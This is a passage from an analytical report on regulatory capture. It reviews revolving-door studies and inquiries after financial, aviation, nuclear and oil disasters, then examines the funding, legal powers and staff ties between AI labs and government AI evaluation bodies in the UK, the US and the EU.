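| Direction | Officials | Evidence | Main result |
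|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Communications commissioners (Gormley) | Commission decisions | Former broadcasters favoured broadcasters more |
| Entry | Communications commissioners (Cohen) | Commission votes | Industry background mattered little |
| Entry | SEC accountants (Kubic and colleagues) | Over 19,000 reviews | Missed more errors by clients of their old firm |
| Exit | Communications commissioners (Cohen) | Commission votes | Moved toward the industry in their final year |
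| Exit | Patent examiners (Tabakovic and Wollmann) | About 1 million applications | Granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to later employers |
| Exit | Insurance commissioners (Tenekedjieva) | 271 careers | Carried out about 9 percent fewer examinations |
| Exit | SEC lawyers (deHaan and colleagues) | 284 civil cases | Pursued cases more aggressively |
| Exit | Bank regulators (Lucca and colleagues) | About 34,000 CVs | Left more often when enforcement was strict |

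The exit results conflict. Tenekedjieva suggests that state regulators are softer than federal ones, but patent examiners are federal employees and were lenient too. The future employer's interests may explain the results better. A law firm that files patents benefits directly when an examiner grants them, and an insurer benefits when a commissioner regulates it lightly. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC sells its skill in court, so it has reason to hire someone who won cases for the agency. Officials in all these jobs could be pursuing their own careers, with opposite effects on the public.

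The timing also depends on whether regulators came from the industry or left for it. Reviewers from accounting firms were most lenient in their first years at the SEC, while communications commissioners who later joined the industry changed their votes in their last years on the commission. Someone who came from an industry and planned to return might be most lenient at the beginning and end of her time in government, and a study that averaged over that whole period would understate both effects.

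There is much less evidence on officials who enter government from industry than on those who leave for it. The only large study of entry in the table examines ties to a former employer. None of these studies reports how officials who came from an industry and never went back compare with colleagues who had no ties to it.

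## What inquiries found after disasters in finance, aviation, nuclear power and oil

Career records show what officials decided but seldom why. After a disaster, investigators can read an agency's emails and question its staff, and some have found officials describing their own closeness to an industry. But a shared outlook is only one reason an agency may go easy on a company. It may also have too few people, lack the legal power to act, face political pressure or have staff who accept gifts. Most inquiries find several of these causes together.

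### Deference at the New York Fed

In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim to work out what the bank should learn from the financial crisis. The New York Fed, which supervises many of the largest American banks, had not seen the crisis coming. Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and a former investment banker, worked with eight senior officials and interviewed dozens of employees. His 27-page report was meant to stay secret, but according to ProPublica, the commission that Congress had created to investigate the crisis released it in 2011 among hundreds of other documents.

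Beim found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses and that managers watered down findings to reach a consensus. Some people believed that supervisors had "paid excessive deference to banks" and so had looked less aggressively for problems. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, but he refused.

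His own diagnosis was milder. In *Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014), which he gave to a Senate subcommittee, he said he had found no evidence that the New York Fed put the banks' interests ahead of the public's. He had found a great deal of timidity, which he called the "weak form" of capture, meaning that a regulator does not strictly enforce rules the industry dislikes. (Carpenter and Moss use "weak capture" for something else, influence that leaves regulation still worth having.)

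Beim attributed this timidity mostly to self-interest and the need for information. He thought that officials who want promotion agree with their colleagues, and that all bright mid-career regulators have some hope of a good job at a regulated company. Regulators also need bankers to explain things to them. In 1979 Beim was building a business at Bankers Trust in swaps, then a new kind of derivative. About a year later the New York Fed politely asked for a lesson, and he spent several hours teaching its officials. They still had only an elementary understanding of swaps compared with the bankers who traded them every day. A regulator can demand a bank's data, but Beim thought that a confrontational one would get no help in understanding it.

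None of this requires officials to admire bankers or identify with them. But Beim also gave ProPublica a cause closer to Kwak's theory, the natural wish to stay on good terms with people one sees every day. His report is good evidence that supervisors were deferential, but it can't establish why. His claim about job hopes was his own belief, and he had not measured their effect.

### What Carmen Segarra recorded

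Beim had urged the New York Fed to hire outspoken experts. In October 2011 it hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks comply with regulations, and stationed her at Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations before the New York Fed fired her, seven months after she started.

Much of the recorded debate was about a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander. In January 2012 Santander needed to show that it had enough capital, so it transferred some of its shares in its Brazilian subsidiary to Goldman, which would hold them for a few years and then give them back. Goldman's fee was $40 million, according to Michael Silva, who led the Fed team at Goldman. Silva thought the deal was "legal but shady", since it made Santander look healthier than it might be. But he told Segarra that the New York Fed's general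 counsel had "reined me in" and didn't want him claiming powers the Fed did not have. That legal limit would have held back even a supervisor who detested Goldman.

The law explains less well how the team behaved in meetings. Segarra found a clause in the contract that seemed to require Goldman to get a "no objection" from the Fed. A Goldman executive said the clause was only for the firm's benefit, and the regulators moved on. Afterwards one examiner worried that they were pushing too hard and might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future. He suggested telling the bank not to take their questions as criticism. ProPublica points out that the law requires banks to provide the information the Fed asks for. The examiner could have replied that the Fed has to know what to ask for, and that Goldman had told it about this deal unprompted. He may have been protecting a source of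 information, as in McCarty's model, or he may have disliked upsetting people he worked beside.

Segarra lost her job after a different dispute. She had concluded that Goldman lacked a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and the Goldman executive responsible for managing conflicts had told her that the bank had no definition of a conflict of interest. Silva then learned that Goldman's code of conduct had a section on conflicts. He wanted her to say that the bank had the basic pieces of a policy but needed to improve it dramatically. She refused, but offered to let her superiors overrule her after she submitted her findings. A week later he fired her. Two compliance experts who had worked as bank examiners told ProPublica that the code did not meet the Fed's guidance. The New York Fed said it had fired her solely for her performance, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit without ruling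 on the merits.

On the recordings, Silva does not sound as if he identified with Goldman. He told his team he had been disappointed in 2008 when its executives at first resisted helping to save Lehman Brothers, because "they weren't thinking as Americans". He also described vomiting from fear during the crisis, and asked the team to push back if the memory swayed his judgement. A supervisor who fears another panic might hesitate to weaken a large bank, whether or not he likes bankers. Silva left for GE Capital in 2013. Beim asked how the possibility of such a job could not have been in the back of Silva's mind, but offered no evidence that it was.

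Segarra, the toughest examiner on the recordings, had come from industry. She had worked at Citigroup, MBNA and Société Générale, and had applied to Goldman several times. Hers is only one case, but it fits the idea that former insiders know where to look. It also suggests how an agency can remain deferential after hiring people who are not. Her manager praised her work but told her to stop saying "definitely" unless others agreed.

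The recordings are limited evidence because Segarra chose what to record while she was in conflict with her colleagues, and journalists chose what to publish. At the same Senate hearing as Beim, Dudley (2014), in *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, defended the New York Fed's record. He said that since 2009 the Federal Reserve had taken 36 public enforcement actions against institutions it supervised, with $1.2 billion in fines, and that the banks in its annual capital review had more than doubled their best-quality capital. An agency can evidently become stricter overall while its staff remain too polite in meetings. But the higher capital owed much to Congress and new international standards, so it is weak evidence about the team at Goldman.

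### The IMF and the countries it admired

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors economies rather than regulating banks. It is supposed to warn its member governments of danger, but it largely failed to do so before 2008. In *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office (2011) attributed the failure partly to "groupthink" and to the "intellectual capture" of IMF staff by other public officials.

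IMF staff accepted the American and British authorities' view that their financial systems were sound. They were uncomfortable challenging central banks that had better data and many highly qualified economists. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office wrote that staff were "sometimes in awe of" these authorities and that this was "perhaps a case of intellectual capture". If those central banks had already absorbed the bankers' outlook, as Buiter and Kwak thought the Fed had, IMF economists could have picked it up from them without ever dealing with a bank.

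Iceland's banking sector grew from about 100 percent of the country's annual output in 2003 to almost 1,000 percent. In 2007 IMF staff nevertheless described the country's medium-term prospects as "enviable". A member of the IMF's board remarked that Iceland was essentially functioning like a hedge fund, but the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that such doubts had no effect on the staff's monitoring. Also in 2007, an internal task force cited the 2006 staff report on the United States as an example of best practice.

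The IMF case allows a comparison that most of these cases don't. Its teams seemed more comfortable giving hard-hitting analysis to smaller advanced economies and emerging markets than to large advanced economies. They raised alarms in some emerging markets despite having less data, so a lack of data can't fully explain their gentleness toward rich countries. Prestige might explain it, but rich countries are also the IMF's largest shareholders. One staff member said that "you're owned by these governments", and several senior people thought that strong dissent could ruin a career. Governments of some large economies openly pressed for softer language. Staff working on the United States reported no overt pressure but were still too optimistic. Awe, self-censorship or honest agreement could explain their optimism about equally well, and the evaluators concede that their weighting of the causes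 was subjective.

In their official response, IMF staff (2011) accepted the recommendations but objected that groupthink is "as much a description as an explanation". They pointed out that the vast majority of financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had also missed the crisis. The few who saw it coming, at least among those the evaluators cited, were macroeconomists with American or British doctorates, much like the IMF's own staff. This is a serious objection to any explanation based on capture. If nearly everyone held the mistaken belief, the IMF's economists could have got it from the same textbooks as everyone else, and their deference to central banks may have contributed little to the error.

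### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly forced the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane in March 2017, relying partly on Boeing employees it had authorised to check designs against its requirements on its behalf.

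Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months on *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) and received an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The report blames the crashes partly on the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight", which it calls the result of regulatory capture. The evidence the staff gathered points to several different problems.

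One was that Boeing concealed a test result from the FAA, though no rule required the company to disclose it. A Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Regulators can't be lenient about a danger they don't know about, so a shared outlook between Boeing and the FAA isn't needed to explain this part of what happened.

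Delegation was another problem. In 2013 one of the Boeing employees authorised to check the plane for the FAA agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. In 2016 an authorised employee raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which later contributed to the two crashes, but did not pass the concerns on to the FAA. The employee had recognised the danger despite working for Boeing, so the FAA was left uninformed because the people checking the plane worked for the company, not because they all believed it was safe.

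The FAA was also short of people who understood the system. It asked a panel of its own staff, NASA experts and foreign aviation regulators to examine the certification. The panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the project, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel also found that the FAA's limited involvement and poor awareness of MCAS left it unable to assess Boeing's plans for certifying the system, and that Boeing's authorised employees had faced "undue pressures".

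The best evidence of a shared outlook concerns the FAA's managers. Several career officials documented cases in which managers, at Boeing's request, overruled agency engineers who had judged a Boeing design potentially unsafe. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43 percent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry, and 49 percent believed it would not address safety concerns. Many thought their senior leaders were too concerned with the industry's business goals.

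Even if Boeing captured the outlook of others at the FAA, it did not capture that of the engineers who worked most closely with its designs. This counts against the idea that contact alone wins regulators over, though a strong professional identity may have protected the engineers, as the surveys of inspectors would suggest. The managers' motives are unclear, because they may have come to see safety as Boeing did, but they also answered to a Congress that had pressed the FAA for years to delegate more. The survey can't settle the question, since it recorded only what employees believed about their leaders.

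### Fukushima and the better-informed operator

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which interviewed 1,167 people and had the legal power to demand documents. In its 2012 report, the commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

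The commission found that the normal relation between regulator and regulated had been reversed. TEPCO knew far more about its plants than the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency did, and it worked through the power companies' federation to delay or soften new rules. Both TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power there. Earlier, another official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had told power companies that they need not plan for a long loss of power, and then asked the companies to write the justification. The investigators had to use their legal powers to get evidence of this from the safety agency.

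The regulators let the industry write their reasons for them, which is about as literal an example of borrowed framing as any inquiry has found. But the officials had apparently already chosen the conclusion, so the episode may show that they depended on the industry more than that it persuaded them. Both TEPCO and the regulators were used to believing that the plants were safe, and the belief was also useful to them. The regulators had publicly committed to it, and a strict new rule would have implied that existing plants were unsafe, which could have helped people who were suing to close them.

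The commission also found ordinary institutional causes. The safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its staff changed posts too often to build expertise. In his preface to the English version, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the commission, also blamed habits such as "reflexive obedience" that he considered part of Japanese culture. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that blaming a culture excuses the individuals who made the decisions. His objection also applies when people attribute a failure to cultural capture without identifying who accepted which belief, and from whom.

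### Inspectors who grew up with the oil industry

The case that looks most like Kwak's theory comes from the Minerals Management Service's district office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, which inspected offshore oil platforms. The Interior Department's inspector general finished a report on the office in March 2010. "Obviously, we're all oil industry," the district manager, Larry Williamson, told investigators. He said that almost all of his inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms. They had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected, and hunted and fished with them.

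The investigators also found that companies had given inspectors meals, hunting and fishing trips, and tickets to sporting events. One inspector visited a company's platforms four times while he was negotiating a job with it. The gifts had mostly stopped by 2007, after the department dismissed a senior official for accepting them. Mary Kendall, the acting inspector general, wrote that she was most worried by how easily people moved between industry and government.

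This inquiry described social ties in more detail than any of the others, but the investigators could establish little about whether those ties made inspections worse. An anonymous letter had alleged that companies filled in inspection forms in pencil and that inspectors then traced over the answers in ink. The investigators examined hundreds of forms and found a few with both pencil and ink, but could not tell whether anyone had falsified them.

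The report became famous because the department released it in May 2010, a month after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. A different office, in New Orleans, was responsible for that well, but many people took the report as an explanation of the spill.

In *Captured by Disaster?*, a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's 2014 book, the political scientist Christopher Carrigan argues that conflicting goals explain the Minerals Management Service's behavior better than capture does. The agency had to lease the seabed for drilling, collect the government's share of the proceeds and regulate safety. Presidents and members of Congress from both parties wanted more domestic oil, as did much of the public, and the leases brought in billions of dollars a year. An agency that put production and revenue ahead of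 safety was therefore doing roughly what elected officials asked, and it would have been tempted to do so even if its inspectors had no personal ties to the oil industry.

Staffing figures support Carrigan. An Interior Department review after the spill found about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, too few to check each one closely, whatever the inspectors thought of the industry. Confidence in offshore drilling also extended well beyond Louisiana. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Barack Obama said that oil rigs generally didn't cause spills any more.

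Conflicting goals explain less about the scandals. In 2008 the inspector general reported gifts, drug use and sexual relationships with industry employees in the agency's Denver office, which sold the oil and gas that companies handed over in place of cash royalties. Collecting revenue was supposedly the goal the agency took most seriously, yet some of its staff were too close to the industry there as well. Politicians may also have wanted more drilling partly because oil companies had lobbied them, as Stigler would expect. In that case the industry would have influenced the agency through Congress, and both accounts would be partly right. But friendships in one Louisiana district can't explain priorities set in Washington, so Carrigan's account still better explains why safety came second across the whole agency.

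### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, more than a decade after Beim's report. Its assets had roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. The following month, the Federal Reserve published a review of how it had supervised the bank, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision.

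Barr's review found that supervisors had noticed many of the bank's problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. But the supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable it had become as it grew, and they did not make it fix the faults quickly enough. They rated its management satisfactory through 2021 and often delayed action to gather more evidence.

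Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticising one. The review traced this to a policy change by the Federal Reserve's leadership after Congress loosened the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent while the number of Federal Reserve supervision staff fell by 3 percent.

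This looks like the timidity that Beim described, but with a clearer cause. The supervisors wrote 31 findings, so they had not adopted the bank's view of itself, but they seem to have doubted that their superiors would support them if they went further. The bank's chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed until the day the bank failed, which led to accusations of capture. However, directors of the regional Fed banks have no role in supervising individual banks. A shared outlook may have mattered more among policymakers who believed supervision had become too heavy, though they could have reached that belief through ideology or honest argument as easily as through contact with bankers.

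Barr had an interest in this conclusion, because he had taken office in July 2022 and his review placed much of the blame on policies adopted under his predecessor.

### Hindsight and the agencies nobody investigates

The other investigators had their own positions too, and these may have influenced which causes they stressed.

| Agency | Who investigated | Best sign of a shared outlook | Other causes |
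|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed | A professor, for its president | Deference to banks | Conformity, need for banks' explanations |
| IMF | Its own evaluation office | Awe of leading central banks | Career fears, power of large members |
| FAA | House committee's Democratic staff | Managers siding with Boeing | Concealment, delegation, few specialists |
| Japan's nuclear regulators | Commission set up by parliament | Faith that plants were safe | Lack of expertise, ministry promoting nuclear power |
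| Lake Charles office | Department's inspector general | Lifelong ties to oil workers | Gifts, job offers, few inspectors |
| Federal Reserve (Silicon Valley Bank) | The Federal Reserve | Little direct evidence | Policy from above, fewer staff |

The two legislative inquiries were the most willing to conclude that the agencies had been captured. They were also the furthest from the agencies, which may have made them more honest or more eager to find fault. That conclusion is convenient for legislators because it draws attention away from the budgets and laws they wrote.

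Hindsight is harder to correct for than an investigator's interests. Once people know that a bank has failed, the memo that predicted it stands out from hundreds of memos about dangers that never materialized. In 2009 IMF staff showed that a new warning system, using data available in 2006, would have marked the United States, Britain and Iceland as at high risk of a financial crisis in 2007. But they designed the system after the crisis, when they knew what to look for. The IMF staff also warned that an institution told to raise more alarms might list risks as a formality, and that governments would then pay less attention. A supervisor who let a doubtful matter go may have been captured or may have made a reasonable judgment that turned out badly.

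Another problem is that these inquiries cover only agencies that had a disaster. Suppose that 80 out of 100 expert agencies recruit heavily from the industries they oversee, the other 20 do not, and 5 percent of each group has a disaster. Four of the five disasters will then be at agencies with close ties to industry, and someone reading the inquiry reports might well blame those ties, although they made no difference. Finding that out requires a comparison with the 95 agencies that had no disaster, and hardly anyone holds an inquiry into those. Looking only at disasters can also hide a real effect of capture, if captured agencies often avoid disaster by luck.

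Comparisons within a case help a little. The Onagawa nuclear plant had the same regulators as Fukushima Daiichi and was closer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake, but it shut down safely. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it on higher ground. Weak regulators left Japan depending on each company's caution, and Tohoku Electric had been more cautious than Fukushima's owner.

Beim provides an even closer comparison, because he had studied the New York Fed before. In 1997, with no crisis to explain, he concluded that its examinations were too absorbed in detail. He recommended that examiners get to know the banks better, start with each bank's strategy for making money, and monitor banks continuously instead of examining them once a year. When he returned in 2009, he found excessive deference. The culture may have changed in those twelve years, and his questions certainly had, since in 1997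 he interviewed bank chief executives and senior Fed officials. But the deference may also have been there in 1997, when nobody had a reason to look for it.

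## Who staffs government AI evaluation bodies and what ties them to the labs

Three public bodies test frontier AI models or have the legal power to do so: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a US centre inside the Department of Commerce, and the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Nobody has held an inquiry into any of them like the ones that followed Fukushima or the 737 MAX crashes, so outsiders rely mostly on official biographies, job advertisements and news reports.

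Two of the three bodies have changed their names. The British one started in 2023 as a taskforce, soon became the AI Safety Institute, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one also started as the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

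### Money and legal powers

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts the US centre's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which would be roughly $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (summer 2026) gives the US centre about $15 million for the year because it adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It puts British funding at almost six times that, or just under $90 million, so the two accounts roughly agree on the British budget. It also reports that the UK institute, AISI, has more than three times as many staff as the US centre. AISI says it has over 100 technical staff.

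The American body was short of money from the start. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, worked there from April 2024 to January 2025. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), he recalled that Congress had never authorised or funded the original institute, so the Department of Commerce paid for it with what amounted to "couch change". He thought one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, because Stanford went on paying him under a law that lets universities and foundations lend people to federal agencies. In the summer of 2026 a House committee was considering a bill that would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law, and a draft of a larger bill would have authorised $100 million.

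Neither the British nor the American body can force a lab to do anything. The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, helping industry write voluntary standards and leading unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The centre is also industry's main point of contact in the US government, and it is supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. It therefore tests the labs' products and also defends their interests abroad, much as the Minerals Management Service both leased the seabed to oil companies and regulated their safety. Transformer reports that some members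 of Congress have discussed moving the centre to another department, because Commerce exists mainly to promote economic growth.

The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. It can also evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through a programming interface or to the source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include refusing access. A lab with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, sixty times what Congress gives the US centre each year.

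The EU AI Office is harder to compare on size because its staff, which the Commission put at more than 125 in 2025, includes lawyers, economists and policy officers, and the Office has many duties besides testing. It also buys some of its expertise from outside. That year the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on the risks of advanced models.

| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
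|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $80–90 million | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the UK total | Over 125 in 2025, many not technical |
| Power to compel labs | None | None | Documents, access and fines |
| Access to models | Labs agree to it | Labs agree to it | Commission can demand it |

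### Testing by permission

To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, evaluators need more than the public version. Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which hides what a model could do if someone got past the refusals. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to give the US centre models with few or no such guardrails, and Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to similar terms in 2024. Evaluators also want access early enough for the lab to fix what they find. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 calls for a framework in which labs can voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly set the limit at 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

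Labs have their own reasons to cooperate. Reich thought the original agreements, which the Biden White House negotiated in 2023, could not have been difficult to reach, because they let companies say they were not grading their own homework. Government testing might also help a company with liability if its model later caused a disaster. To Reich's knowledge, no company had withdrawn by the time he left the institute in January 2025. But he often worried that people would mistake a government test for a certificate of safety, when the institute had checked for only a few specific dangers.

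If a lab stops cooperating with a government evaluator, the lab loses a useful endorsement and the evaluator can test only what the public can buy from that lab. Bank supervisors are in a stronger position than the British or American evaluators because the law requires banks to hand over what supervisors ask for.

The British institute has depended on the labs' goodwill from the beginning. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its staff routinely work with the labs. *Sub Team Lead*, a job advertisement for the team that attacks models to find weaknesses, describes the post as a key point of contact with frontier labs and names Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI as collaborators.

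The arrangement does produce findings. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the US centre. The US centre may have reported its findings privately, but the difference is consistent with the gap in funding and staff between the two bodies.

### From the labs into government

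People from the labs have held the most senior technical posts in both the British and the American bodies. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI and is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked on machine learning for ten years when he joined. He writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. He may have since left the post, because one of the institute's web pages still lists him as chief scientist but another calls him "Former Chief Scientist". The research director, Chris Summerfield, is an Oxford neuroscientist who has also worked at DeepMind.

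The institute's other leaders have different backgrounds. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor and entrepreneur.

The best-known recruit in the United States is Paul Christiano, who led research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He contributed to a method that labs later used widely, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. In April 2024 he joined the AI Safety Institute as head of AI safety. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes the job as designing and conducting tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that matter to national security.

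Christiano also had ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), which draws partly on the Financial Times, reports that he once shared a home with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. He had also belonged to a body that oversees Anthropic, which he left when he entered government. A register of former employers would have shown his time at OpenAI but neither link to Anthropic.

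Most of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's first leadership team had not come from a lab. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Christiano and four others, including Reich. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, had come from the White House. The EU AI Office's first director, Lucilla Sioli, was a long-serving Commission official.

No public census shows how many AI evaluators came from the labs, although researchers had such figures for Dutch financial supervisors and for the SEC's reviewers. AISI has advertised "alumni from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, and top universities" without giving numbers, and it describes its technical staff only as having experience in industry, academic and nonprofit labs. The biographies of a few leaders are a poor substitute, because an agency trying to recruit has good reason to advertise its most famous former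 lab researchers.

A count of staff who came from labs would also hide differences between them. It would include someone who wrote policy at OpenAI five years ago, a safety researcher who left after a disagreement, and an engineer who was building models last month. Their ties to their former employers may have little in common, and whether those ties affect their judgement is a separate question.

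### From government to the labs

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, announced that Christiano was joining its board. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the company, and became a non-voting observer on the board of the business. The foundation presented him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

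According to the announcement, Christiano remains in government as a senior technical adviser at the US centre, but will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The government had hired him to design and run those evaluations. His recusal limits the conflict of interest, but the centre has lost one of its most experienced testers for that work.

Kelly, the first director, had not worked at a lab before she took the job. She left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year. Christiano also left, but he returned to an organisation he had worked for previously.

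Several people who shaped AI policy but did not test models have also taken roles at the labs. Dean Ball, who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in July 2026, according to Financial News. Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board in February. In September it hired Matt Clifford, who had just stepped down as chair of a British government research agency. Sunak, who hosted the Downing Street meeting, now advises Anthropic.

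These examples don't show how common such moves are, because someone who leaves an evaluation body for a university or a charity rarely makes the news. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) follows people from one administration into the industry, so it may help give a fuller record of exits. It can't show what share of evaluators eventually leave for a lab, because that requires the names of those who stayed.

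### Pay

The British institute pays well for a government body. Its *Sub Team Lead* advertisement lists a salary of £105,000 to £145,000, including an allowance for technical skills. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000.

Labs pay far more than the federal government. In 2025 Anthropic advertised research posts in San Francisco with base salaries above $300,000, plus shares in the company. A researcher moving from such a post to the top of the federal pay scale would lose at least a third of their salary, before counting the shares. Shares they already own may be worth more than either salary, and a researcher who keeps them has a financial tie to the lab as well as any cultural one.

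The pay gap probably affects who applies. People who take the pay cut may care more about public service than their former colleagues do, or they may already have made enough money not to mind. The gap also means evaluators can usually earn much more by leaving. Patent examiners were in much the same position with the law firms that hired them.

### Four days in April

Collin Burns started work as director of the US centre on Monday 20 April 2026. The White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Burns had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic.

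Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had told the Pentagon that the military could not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, the Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

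The Commerce Department gave no reason for the change. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The two accounts differ on whether Burns ever held the job, and the Post relied on anonymous sources. They don't conflict about the reason, though, and Transformer also attributes the removal partly to hostility toward Anthropic.

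Burns is the clearest case so far of an evaluator losing a job over a tie to a lab. But the reported worry was about one company the government was fighting, rather than lab experience in general. A rule against hiring from industry would apply equally to a researcher from OpenAI or Google. When someone is removed because the White House dislikes their last employer, the remaining staff also learn which labs it is safe to have friends at.

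His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, three months after his appointment. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering who became director of NIST at the end of June, was also the centre's acting director.

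### The end of public reports

Fall's short tenure coincided with a struggle over who should test AI models and who should see the results. In May the Commerce Department removed from its website, without explanation, a section describing the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its reports on models while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarised. The order required the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, which some officials thought duplicated the centre's work.

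Secrecy had a plausible security reason. The Journal connected the instruction to growing fears that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed public account of a model's capabilities might help an attacker. But outsiders can't check unpublished tests. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre had exposed security flaws in Chinese models.

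The centre was still publishing on 17 July, when NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

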